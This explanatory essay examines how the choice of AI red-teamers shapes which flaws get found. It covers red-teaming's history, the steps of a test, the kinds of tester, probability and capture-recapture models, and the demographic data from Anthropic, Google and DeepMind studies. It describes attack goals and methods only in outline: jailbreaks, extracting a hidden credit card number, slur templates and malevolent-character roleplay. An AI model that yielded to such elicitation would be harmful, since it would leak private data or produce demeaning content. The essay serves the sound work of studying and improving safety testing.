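# Who tests AI systems for harm, and how the choice of testers shapes what is found

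## What do red-teamers, bounty hunters and content moderators do?

Red-teamers deliberately try to make an AI system produce harmful or unwanted behaviour so that its makers learn of the problem. With a chatbot, this mostly involves writing messages, called prompts. The red-teamer reads each reply and rewords the prompt until the system does something its developer wanted to prevent, such as giving out private information or insulting an ethnic group. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

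Bounty hunters look for flaws under a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws that fall within published rules. Content moderators review material that people have posted or generated online and decide whether it breaks a platform's rules.

### Origins of the term

The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) starts with the US military during the Cold War, when red meant the Soviet Union. In both accounts, some members of one's own side played the enemy and attacked the plan to expose its weak points before a real enemy could.

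The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, brought red teaming into computing in the 1980s, when its teams began probing the security of classified systems. In June 1997 the agency played the attacker in an unannounced Defense Department exercise that included mock cyber attacks. Other organisations hired specialists, at first called "tiger teams", to test them in the same way.

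*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on the security risks of AI, proposed extending red-teaming to AI systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Even so, few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, President Biden used it eight times in an executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded.

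The meaning of "red-teaming" changed when the term was applied to AI. A security red-teamer breaks into a network or a building, whereas an AI red-teamer may never hack anything. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, published in October 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, likens prompting a chatbot into bad behaviour to stress-testing software. Majumdar and colleagues complain instead that military red teams questioned whole plans, including whether to go ahead at all, while AI companies mostly look for faults in a model they have already built. The change greatly widened the choice of testers, because an attack in plain English needs no programming and almost anyone can attempt it.

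### The steps of a test

Before testing begins, the organisers write a threat model, which describes the system, the people who might use or misuse it, what could go wrong and who would be harmed. A CSET survey of testing tools gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about law. Its users are ordinary people without legal training, it might give them false advice, and someone who relied on that advice could face a fine or a court sanction. The threat model determines which tests are fair and which replies count as harmful. A red-teamer working from this one would look for invented statutes, but would have no particular reason to check whether people who write in dialect get worse answers.

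Ahmad and colleagues report that internal teams at OpenAI generally make the first decisions about what to test before recruiting outsiders, who then expand or refine the list. For GPT-4, a language model, the company prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For DALL-E 3, it put more emphasis on misleading pictures and on bias in how pictures represent people.

The organisers then recruit testers. They may look for a mix of professions, ages, languages and countries, or for a particular expertise, and they judge candidates by rough signals such as degrees, careers and reputation. Some candidates decline, and organisers sometimes let testers opt out of a topic or pick topics they can tolerate, so a team that looks complete may still leave a subject untested.

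Testers need access to the system, and the version they get limits what they can learn. An early model without safeguards shows what the system can do, but it differs from the product the public will use. The released product has all its safeguards in place, but by then users may already have encountered the harm. The interface also limits who can take part, since people who cannot program can use a chat window but not a code library. Organisers must also decide how much to tell testers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in which detailed instructions steer everyone towards problems the organisers already suspect, and vague ones may yield little that bears on real use.

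The red-teamer then starts the conversation in character, which may be that of a villain, such as a harasser or terrorist, or of someone with no bad intent. Gillespie and colleagues give the example of a user with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. A tester of the legal chatbot might pose as a tenant facing eviction and press it for a precedent that would settle the case. The tester decides which character to play, which line of questions to drop and when to stop, and each decision leaves other conversations untried.

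An annotator reads the conversation and judges whether the output was harmful. The annotator is often not the person who ran the test, although in early tests at Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, the same workers did both jobs. Software can also do the judging. CSET examined 18 tools that run tests directly on a model. More than half used another AI model to score the replies, and none explicitly provided for human scoring. Using software to write the prompts, judge the replies, or do both is called automated red-teaming. Any judge, human or software, needs to know the subject being tested. An annotator who knows no law, for example, may well pass a confident answer that cites a nonexistent case.

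The red-teamer also files a report. OpenAI's usual format includes the prompts and replies, the type of problem, a risk rating and notes on how the tester reached it. The report leaves out anything the tester thought too trivial to write down.

Finally, the developer's staff check whether an existing policy covers the behaviour. If none does, they consider whether to write one or to change what they want from the model. Some findings lead to a specific fix. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it occasionally imitated the user's own voice, and OpenAI built safeguards and an automated check against this. Developers can also reuse red-teamers' prompts after the test ends. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts from the ones red-teamers had written. The subjects that a few people happened to try can therefore shape later rounds of testing in which they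 take no part.

For other findings, readers of published reports usually learn more about what testers found than about what happened afterwards. Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises on which companies or event organisers had published material. All six found problem behaviour, and none led a developer to withhold the model. The reports often left out details of the fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes had worked. Six cases is a small sample, however, and companies may do a good deal that they never publish.

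### Five kinds of tester

Zhang, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that organisers draw on employees, contracted experts, crowdworkers, volunteers and ordinary users. To understand who finds what, it helps to sort testers by how they come to the work.

In-house staff test AI systems as part of their job. Some large companies have a dedicated red team, and elsewhere people in safety, product or legal departments do the testing. In-house testers can start earliest and can work on systems whose details the company will not show to outsiders.

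Invited experts are outsiders whom the developer picks for their knowledge. Scientists, for example, tested OpenAI's o1 models on protocols for biological experiments. Experts may work alone, through a university group or through a specialist firm, and they tend to get looser instructions and more time than other outsiders. In two of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, pre-release testing lasted six or seven months.

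Crowdworkers take short paid tasks, typically through an online platform or a contractor, and need no special background. Anthropic told several hundred of them to "make the AI behave badly". The company released a dataset of 38,961 attacks alongside *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and other researchers have since used the dataset.

Organisers of bounties and competitions publish rules and a reward, and testers decide for themselves whether to enter. Bug bounties long dealt with security holes, but in March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). A bounty's rules strongly influence who enters. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI does not pay for a jailbreak (a way round a model's restrictions) that produces only rude language or easily found information. The company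 also runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks.

Participants in public events test in person, often with no experience. The best-known case is the Generative AI Red Team challenge at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2023. Friedler, Singh and colleagues describe it in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*. More than 2,200 people tested language models from eight developers in 50-minute slots. They chose among 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to claim to be a licensed therapist. Judges accepted about half of the submissions as showing a real vulnerability. The credit card challenge drew more than 2,000 entries. The organisers had fixed the challenges in advance, so nobody could score by finding a problem the organisers had not thought of, and some participants doubted that the event counted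 as red-teaming.

The categories overlap. Professional red-teamers also went to DEF CON, and people who press "thumbs down" on a bad reply do a small part of the same work without meaning to attack anything.

### Content moderators and data labellers

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who handle online content for a living, describes three related jobs. Content moderators review text, photos, audio and video and flag whatever may break a platform's rules. Red-teamers imitate bad actors to find out whether a product will generate or promote such material. Data labellers follow guidelines to sort and tag the same types of content that moderators review, which helps developers train AI models. By these definitions, an annotator who grades red-team conversations is doing a kind of data labelling.

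Some people do more than one of these jobs. Of the 67 workers who answered the *AURA* survey, 25 did at least two, including five of the nine who did red-teaming. The researchers found respondents through contacts and referrals, so the survey can't show how common this overlap is.

All of these workers can face similar kinds of disturbing material: graphic violence, hate speech, sexual content, child abuse and self-harm. Moderators review material that other people have already made, while red-teamers have to get the system to produce it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) mention testers who take on the outlook and coded language of white supremacists to see whether a model will write racist content. They call this "interactional labor" and argue that it carries psychological risks of its own.

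The difference also affects what each worker can miss. Platform users eventually post things that nobody at the company had imagined, and moderators see some of them. Red-teamers are occasionally surprised, as when GPT-4o imitated a user's voice, but they mostly see only what they thought to ask for.

### Security flaws and social harms

Some failures are obvious to nearly everyone. If a chatbot gives away a credit card number that it was supposed to keep secret, the attack has worked, no matter who reads the transcript. Feffer and colleagues call a risk "consentive" when people agree on what the problem is and how dangerous it is. Their examples include leaks of training data and computer code with security holes. They call a risk "dissentive" when people disagree about the definition, the danger, or both. Hate speech is the standard example, but they also include instructions for building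 a bomb, partly because related information appears in encyclopaedias and popular novels.

These are two ends of a scale that does not quite match the usual division between AI security (defending systems against attackers) and AI safety (reducing harm from misuse or malfunction). For example, Feffer and colleagues count a phishing email written by a model as consentive, even though the model was misused and nobody broke into it.

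In a review of 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, meaning outputs that two reasonable annotators could judge differently, and 19 dealt only with consentive risks, on which they would agree. The review describes this as misplaced effort, since some of the behaviour being tested may be acceptable in context. That conclusion is open to doubt, because the level of disagreement about a harm doesn't show how much damage it does.

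Organisers can narrow the disagreement by defining what they are testing for beforehand. Friedler and colleagues warn that a test for "fairness" without a definition will end in argument over whether a given result was fair. One challenge at DEF CON was to make a model assert that people of a certain group are less "valuable" than others. The organisers specified that this could mean less important in general, of less moral worth or less deserving of human rights, which gave judges something to score against. Under such a precise definition, however, a demeaning joke might earn no points because it asserts nothing about anyone's worth.

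A tester with skill and patience can get a model to reveal a credit card number, and anyone can then confirm the leak. A demeaning stereotype may take no skill to produce, but if the tester sees nothing wrong with it and goes on to the next prompt, no annotator or engineer will hear of it.

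## How can the choice of testers change what a test finds?

Before a developer hears about a flaw, a tester has to try the topic, get the system to produce the harmful output, recognise it as harmful and report it. The chance that a tester does all four is the product of the chances of each step succeeding once the earlier ones have.

Take the chatbot that answers legal questions, and suppose it gives worse answers to people who write in dialect. A tester might have a 0.5 chance of thinking to write in dialect, a 0.5 chance of then asking a question on which the answers differ, a 0.5 chance of noticing that the answer is worse, and a 0.8 chance of bothering to write it up. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10. Someone who does reasonably well at every step still surfaces this flaw only one time in ten. (The numbers are illustrative, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

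Because the chances multiply, the overall chance is zero if any one of them is zero. A skilled attacker who never thinks to test dialect will not find the flaw, and neither will someone who regularly writes in dialect but assumes the poor answers are normal. Different choices in selecting testers also affect different steps. Letting testers opt out of a topic lowers the chance that they try it, while hiring for technical skill raises the chance that they elicit the harm if they try. A bounty that pays nothing for some kinds of flaw may discourage people from both looking for them and reporting them.

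Usability researchers, who watch people use a product to see where they run into trouble, have long used a shorter version of this reasoning. Nielsen and Landauer (1993) write in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* that for a test to find a problem, the user has to experience it and the experimenter has to realise that they did.

### From one tester to a hundred

A tester who finds a flaw with probability p misses it with probability 1 − p. If testers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is the product of their chances of missing it, which is (1 − p)ⁿ for n testers with the same p.

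A hypothetical team of 100 testers has 95 people of type A and 5 of type B. The types could be any division that affects who can find a flaw, such as programmers and nurses, or people who do and don't speak a certain language. Everyone on the team has a 3% chance of finding one common flaw, so the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Only type B testers can find a second flaw, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. That is over three times anyone's chance of finding the common flaw, but because there are only five type B testers, the chance that they all miss the second flaw is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

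| Team | Chance that everyone misses the common flaw | Chance that everyone misses the flaw only type B can find |
|---|---|---|
| 95 type A, 5 type B | 5% | 59% |
| 950 type A, 5 type B | almost zero | 59% |
| 80 type A, 20 type B | 5% | 12% |

Adding 855 more type A testers makes the team almost ten times as large but doesn't improve the chance of finding the flaw that only type B can find. Replacing 15 type A testers with type B cuts the chance of missing it to 0.9²⁰, or 12%, without enlarging the team. The team is still just as likely to find the common flaw, since type B testers find it as often as type A testers do. If they were worse at it, the organisers would face a trade-off between finding one flaw and finding the other.

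A bigger team does help if the organisers recruit from a pool that includes type B. If 5% of recruits are type B, a team of 400 would include the 20 needed.

The example also depends on type A testers being unable to find the flaw. Suppose instead that each has a 1% chance, perhaps because they recognise this harm a tenth as often as type B testers do. The original team of 100 then misses the flaw only 23% of the time, and adding 855 more type A testers brings that below 0.01%. So adding testers of the same type can make up for a low chance of finding a flaw, but not for having no chance at all. Experiments on tester identity offer some evidence about which of these applies to real groups.

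The remedy depends on which step fails. If type A testers never try the topic, the organisers can tell them to. If they get the harmful output but see nothing wrong with it, type B annotators could catch it by reading the same transcripts. Type B people need to hold the conversations themselves only when eliciting the harm takes knowledge that type A testers lack.

Real testers are rarely independent, however. They share instructions, swap tips and often send their transcripts to the same annotators. The 20 type B testers, each with a 0.10 chance of surfacing the flaw, together miss it 12% of the time if they are independent. If a single annotator judges all their transcripts and has a 50% chance of failing to recognize the harm, each tester's chance is still 0.10 as long as each has a 0.20 chance of producing an example. At least one of the 20 will almost certainly produce one, but the team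 still misses the flaw about 51% of the time because all their results depend on the same person's judgment.

### How many testers are enough?

*Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) gives the number of usability problems found by n users as N(1 − (1 − L)ⁿ), where N is the total number of problems in the design and L is the share that a single user reveals. Across many projects, L averaged 31%. At that rate, five users reveal about 85% of the problems and fifteen reveal nearly all of them. Nielsen advised anyone who could afford fifteen users to run three tests with five users each and fix the design between tests.

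Nielsen and Landauer fitted the curve to tests of eleven products, and L varied widely around the average. For an office software suite it was only 0.12, so five users would find 47% of the problems. Fifteen people tested the suite and found 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person each. Because more than half the problems turned up only once, a sixteenth user would probably have found new ones.

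Three groups of evaluators inspected one of the eleven products, a banking system with a voice-response interface. On average, a non-specialist found 22% of the known problems, a usability specialist 41%, and a specialist in both usability and that kind of interface 60%. Nielsen and Landauer fitted a separate curve to each group. The curves for both groups of specialists levelled off at 16 problems, the number the system was known to have. The non-specialists' curve levelled off at 12, presumably because they hardly ever spotted some of the problems. An organiser who had employed only non-specialists would have seen fewer and fewer new findings and wrongly concluded that the job was nearly done.

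The formula also uses one average rate for all problems, although Nielsen and Landauer knew that some are much easier to find than others. It can therefore greatly overestimate how many problems a test will find. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and each user has a 60% chance of revealing each easy problem and a 2% chance of revealing each hard one. The average is still 31%, but five users now find 54% of the problems instead of 84%, and fifteen find 63% instead of nearly all. The first few testers find the easy problems, and later testers mostly find the same ones. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* states more carefully that five users find 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users, given the tasks set and the kind of user tested.

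Nielsen wrote in the original article that the formula holds only for comparable people who will use a site in fairly similar ways, so a site for children and parents needs testers from both groups. Nielsen recommended testing three or four people from each of two groups, or three from each of three or more groups, because different groups still run into many of the same problems.

The number in the rule of five is of little use for red-teaming, because many harms that worry AI developers turn up far less often than a confusing menu does. If each tester has a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, a company needs about 1,900 testers for an 85% chance of finding it. Nielsen's advice about distinct groups applies better, but a company testing a general-purpose chatbot may not know which groups differ in ways that matter for the test.

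### Estimating what nobody has found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers adopted this method, called capture–recapture, in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain in software after people have inspected it, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

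Suppose one red team finds 40 flaws and a second, working separately, finds 30, including 20 that the first team also found. The second team has found half of the flaws the first team found. If it has also found half of all the flaws, there are 60 in total (40 × 30 ÷ 20). The teams have found 50 different flaws between them, so about 10 remain undiscovered.

The estimate relies on a weak assumption, that the second team does as well on the flaws the first team missed as on those it found. Suppose the system has another 40 flaws in a language that nobody on either team speaks, bringing the true total to 100. The teams still find 40 and 30 flaws, with 20 shared, so the estimate is still 60 and the organisers still believe they are ten flaws short of a complete list. More testers of the same kind would make the two lists overlap more and the organisers more confident in the wrong answer.

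Smaller differences in how hard flaws are to find also distort the estimate. If a system has 25 easy flaws that each team finds 80% of the time and 75 hard ones that each finds 20% of the time, each team will typically find 35 flaws, with 19 in common. The estimate is then 64, when the true number is 100. But if two teams divide the topics between them, the estimate will be far too high because they will share few findings.

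When two teams share a blind spot, replacing one with a team that doesn't share it can correct the estimate. Suppose the first team still finds 40 flaws and can't find the 40 in the unfamiliar language, but the new second team finds half of all the flaws, including half of those in that language. The second team finds 50 flaws, 20 of which the first team also found, so the estimate is 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100, the correct total. A second team of testers unlike the first therefore adds its own findings and makes the estimate of what remains more trustworthy.

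Even then, the estimate is rough. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested several versions of the method on data from actual inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low.

### The Hong–Page theorem

People who argue for mixed teams often cite a stronger claim, that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individuals. Hong and Page (2004) make this claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They are writing about "functional" diversity, which means differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. They distinguish these from differences of identity such as race, gender or age, which may or may not accompany functional differences.

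Hong and Page's main evidence is a computer simulation. They arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value up to 100. Each problem solver was a rule made up of three step lengths between 1 and 12. From a starting point, it checked the points those distances ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps reached a higher one. In a group, each solver took over where the previous one had stopped. Groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, and groups of ten picked at random reached 94.53. The random solvers were slightly worse individually, but the best ones tended to use similar steps and so stopped at the same points.

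Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the result. It has four main assumptions:

- A solver never leaves the group with a worse solution than it started from.
- No solver can always find the best solution alone.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group will beat an equally large group of the top performers from a bigger random pool. In the proof, as the random group grows, it eventually includes, for each sticking point, someone who can get past it, so the group always reaches the best solution. As the bigger pool grows, it comes to contain so many copies of the best solver that the top performers are all copies of that solver and get stuck at the same points.

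In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. It was wrong because Hong and Page had not ruled out ties between solutions, and Thompson built a counterexample with three solvers in which a tie defeats the result. Thompson illustrated the triviality with a die whose faces stand for six solvers. Fifty throws choose a random group, which almost certainly contains all six solvers. The group of top performers is chosen by throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty, which will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same solver. Unsurprisingly, all six working together outdo one working alone. The result also has little bearing on hiring, because nobody can pick fifty people from six applicants.

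Thompson also reran Hong and Page's simulation and got the same result, but disputed their explanation. When Thompson chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random group. Thompson concluded that the random groups succeeded because of randomness, which is well known to help algorithms.

In a reply published with The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*, Page concedes that the assumption about ties was missing but treats this as a technicality, since random values almost never tie exactly. Page also accepts that the conditions are strong and that ability beats diversity under other conditions. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", though it finds value in the discussion of randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness,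 Trumps Ability* also rejects the randomness explanation.

The best evidence on randomness goes against Thompson. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes with groups of nine, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. They then assembled groups whose members' step lengths covered as many of the available numbers as possible, and these groups did significantly better than random ones. Thompson's maximally diverse groups had failed because Hong and Page's measure of diversity counts the rules (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, even though both use the same steps.

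Grim and colleagues also found that the main result, the random groups' lead over the best individuals, depends on how the problem is set up. A high score on a random landscape is mostly luck, because a rule that does well on one landscape does no better than others on the next. When the researchers smoothed the landscapes so that neighbouring points had similar values, skill began to carry over from one problem to another, as one would expect of real experts. The best individuals narrowly beat the random groups once the landscapes were smooth enough. Giving the solvers a wider range of step lengths restored the random groups' lead.

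Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, agrees with Thompson about the theorem itself. He also proves a rival "ability trumps diversity" theorem from different assumptions, to show how much the result depends on the assumptions chosen. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

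That seems about right, and the theorem is a poor basis for decisions about red teams in any case. Its solvers take turns working on a single problem, and they all agree on which solutions are better. Red-teamers mostly search separately for many flaws, and those looking for demeaning stereotypes may not agree on what counts as a find. That disagreement is one of the main reasons to care who they are. The example with type A and type B testers doesn't depend on the theorem, because it requires only a flaw that some people can find and others can't. The most useful idea from the dispute is probably Grim and colleagues' finding about coverage, which suggests choosing testers for what they add to the team's coverage rather than at random or by individual score.

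### Measuring the effect of selection

To learn whether the choice of testers mattered, the organisers would first have to sort reports into distinct flaws and record which testers found each one. Counting testers or successful attacks isn't enough, because a thousand reports might describe the same ten flaws.

The organisers would also need data that a normal report leaves out. They would have to log the topics each tester tried, declined or gave up on, and the conversations in which a tester got a harmful reply but didn't flag it. A second set of annotators could review a sample of unflagged transcripts to find what the testers had missed. This panel would have to include people of both types, or it would miss the same things. With these records, the organisers could estimate each of the four chances separately for each type of tester and see where any difference arose.

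Comparisons between groups of testers are hard to interpret if testers choose their own topics, since those who choose to test for racist output may differ from other testers in skill or patience as well as background. Randomly assigning topics and giving everyone equal time and the same version of the system would remove much of this problem, though the testers could still differ from people who never joined.

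The most direct experiment would compare two teams of type A testers with a mixed team of the same size and count the flaws that only one team found. Any two teams will differ somewhat by luck, so the mixed team's unique findings would be weak evidence that the mix matters unless they outnumbered the flaws that one type A team found and the other missed. If the type A teams caught up after receiving better instructions, the gap would have come from how topics were assigned rather than who was recruited.

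Organisers could also plant flaws, so that they know how many there are to find. With 20 planted flaws that only type B testers can find, a team with five of these testers should catch about 8 and a team with twenty about 18, a difference large enough to see in a single exercise. But organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have already thought of. For other kinds, they have to wait until after release and check whether the harms that testers missed and users reported cluster in particular topics, languages or groups of people.

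## Who tests AI systems, according to published reports?

To study how the choice of testers affects results, researchers need to know who the testers were, but developers seldom publish their age, ethnicity or education. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming study from Google DeepMind, notes that very few red-teaming reports document the demographics of annotators. *STAR* does document them, as do Anthropic's study of crowdworkers and Google's testing of a chatbot called LaMDA, both from 2022, before ChatGPT came out. All three projects recruited only in the United States.

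### Anthropic's 2022 study

Anthropic collected the 38,961 attacks released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* from 324 US crowdworkers between November 2021 and June 2022. It recruited 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Anthropic found that they could complete at least ten conversations an hour, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

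A worker began by writing a short description of the planned attack, then chatted with an AI assistant, usually for up to four turns. Anthropic suggested a few topics but let workers choose their own. It asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation, and encouraged them to stay within their own risk tolerance. At every turn the assistant offered two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. Anthropic did not define "harmful", which it considered complex and subjective, and relied on the workers' judgment. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded.

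Anthropic also used many of the crowdworkers' choices between replies to train a second model that scores how harmless a reply is, and then used the scores to make its assistants safer. The crowdworkers' judgments about which reply was worse therefore influenced how those assistants behaved.

The study was also an experiment on safety methods. Anthropic randomly assigned workers to assistants of three sizes and four types, without telling them which they had:

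- a plain language model with no specific safeguard
- a model whose prompt included examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations
- a model that wrote 16 replies and showed only the two with the best harmlessness scores
- a model trained, by a method called reinforcement learning, to write replies that scored well

By the harmlessness scores, larger versions of the reinforcement-learning model were harder to attack, while size made no clear difference for the other models. The model that discarded 14 of its 16 replies was the hardest to attack overall, although it often stayed harmless by evading the question.

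These results held when Anthropic accounted for differences between workers, which were large. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Some workers sped things up with a template that asked for a term beginning with a certain letter that insulted a certain group, then changed the letter and the group.

Anthropic later hired reviewers through Upwork to read 1,000 of the conversations, with three reviewers for each. They often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when Anthropic reduced the five-point ratings to success or failure.

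The reviewers also labelled the topics. Discrimination, hate speech and incitement to violence were among the most common, and child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common. Workers picked their own topics, so these counts reflect what they were willing to try as well as what occurred to them.

Testers apparently did not think of some attacks. Anthropic saw no attempts to get harmful computer code from the models, although the models were trained partly on code. Its staff found that asking the assistant to play a malevolent character worked, but this method does not appear in the released data. Other workers tried subjects they may not have been qualified to judge, such as how to make methamphetamine.

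### Who Anthropic's crowdworkers were

Anthropic asked the workers to fill in a demographic survey, and 115 of the 324 did. Of these, 81.7% were white, 8.7% Black and 2.6% Asian. One person, or 0.9%, was Hispanic. Nobody was aged 18 to 24, and only two people were 65 or older. About 64% had a college or graduate degree. (Anthropic gives slightly different figures elsewhere in the same paper: 79% white and 66% with degrees.)

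Anthropic compared its workers' race and education with census figures. White people made up 75.8% of the US population, so Anthropic described them as slightly over-represented among the workers. The gap in education was much wider, since only 32.9% of the public had a degree.

The first comparison probably makes the group look more representative than it was. The Census Bureau asks about Hispanic origin separately from race, so its 75.8% includes white people who are Hispanic. Without them, the figure was about 59%. Anthropic's survey listed Hispanic as an alternative to white, and each person appears once in its table. Some Hispanic workers may have ticked "white", so the fairest benchmark is between 59% and 76%.

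About 19% of the US population was Hispanic at the time. At that rate, about 22 of the 115 respondents would have been Hispanic, but only one was. Suppose an assistant had a flaw that only Hispanic testers could find, and each had a 10% chance of finding it. The chance of missing the flaw would be 90% with one such tester, but about 10% with 22 working independently. Experiments would be needed to show whether real flaws behave like this, and a group with so few Hispanic members would have been a poor choice for them.

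Even these figures describe only about a third of the 324 workers. The other 209 did not complete the survey and may have differed from those who did. The survey alone can't show whether the one Hispanic respondent was the only Hispanic worker or one of dozens.

The survey also does not show who wrote most of the attacks. If the 50 most active workers were much younger or more diverse than the rest, the dataset would reflect that even though the survey did not. Anthropic could not check this because it had collected the demographic data anonymously and could not link people's backgrounds to their attacks. For the same reason, it could not study whether background affected what people tried or how well they did.

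### Google's more mixed groups

Google asked one group of people to converse with its LaMDA chatbot and another to judge the replies. The first group consisted of employees and crowdworkers. Some of their conversations were ordinary, some were about sensitive topics, and some were attempts to provoke unsafe replies. The second group consisted of 116 crowdworkers from an outside supplier. Google tried to recruit a representative range of people for both tasks.

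For *STAR*, Google DeepMind recruited 313 people, who produced 8,360 conversations in January 2024. 225 of them red-teamed and 286 annotated, so at least 198 did both. Weidinger and colleagues aimed for an even spread of genders and ethnic groups, partly to compare in-group with out-group annotators.

| | Anthropic red-teamers | LaMDA conversations | LaMDA annotators | *STAR*, both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
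| White | 81.7% | 62% | 41% | 55.3% |
| Black | 8.7% | 13% | 27% | 24.3% |
| Hispanic | 0.9% | 14% | 15% | 12.8% |
| Asian | 2.6% | 22% | 11% | 7.3% |
| Women | 52.2% | 37% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Aged 18–24 | 0% | 6% | 11% | 14.4% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.2% | 56% | 34% | 36.7% |
| College degree or higher | 64.3% | 91% | 77% | not given |

The columns are only roughly comparable. Google's figures count some people in more than one ethnic group, and its figures for LaMDA conversations count some volunteers more than once because they took part repeatedly. In *STAR*, the background of 10.5% of participants is unknown, and leaving them out raises the white share from 55% to about 62%.

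The people who held conversations with LaMDA were more often white, male and highly educated than the annotators who judged those conversations. Even a diverse group of annotators could judge only the topics that this narrower group raised.

A balanced group can be hard to recruit even when researchers try. *STAR* fell short of its targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. A group that is balanced on one characteristic may also be unbalanced on others. The *STAR* participants were fairly mixed by ethnicity, but 43.5% were Christian and only 1.3%, about four people, were Muslim. This mattered little for a study of race and gender, but a company that used the same group to look for anti-Muslim stereotypes would be relying on very few people with direct experience of them.

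Other apparent differences come from the questionnaires. In Anthropic's survey, 92% of respondents reported no disability, compared with 45.7% of participants in Google DeepMind's *STAR*. But Google DeepMind's survey included anxiety, which 32.6% reported, and depression, while Anthropic's listed mainly difficulties with hearing, sight, thinking, movement and self-care. The two groups may therefore have been more similar than they appear.

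None of these groups can represent users outside the United States. *STAR* tested its model only in English, and Google told the people talking to LaMDA to use English too. A Spanish speaker in either project could draw on knowledge of Hispanic culture but could not test whether the model behaved worse in Spanish.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a two-sentence passage about crowdworkers. Anthropic writes that it finds workers through "data work platforms" for tasks that include adversarial testing, and that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices. The passage does not say how many workers there were, which countries they were from or what languages they spoke. Anthropic's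 2022 paper disclosed far more about its testers, giving their number, pay and recruitment sites, along with the partial demographic survey, though a research paper and a system card have different purposes.

Anthropic gives more detail about its experts' knowledge, though not which countries they came from. It ran most of the evaluations in-house but also used outside specialists and organisations. To test whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, it used panels of experts in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence. A separate exercise grouped five biologists with PhDs with specialists in using language models, and the biologists in two of the groups had a background in plant disease. For the first time, a group of Anthropic's own science fellows also joined the red-teaming.

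The chemistry panel's results also show why the choice of experts matters. Panel members rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Two chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. With so few ratings, replacing one chemist could noticeably change the overall result. The 0 might reflect a different scenario, a different way of questioning the model or a stricter standard, and readers could not tell which from the chemist's job title alone.

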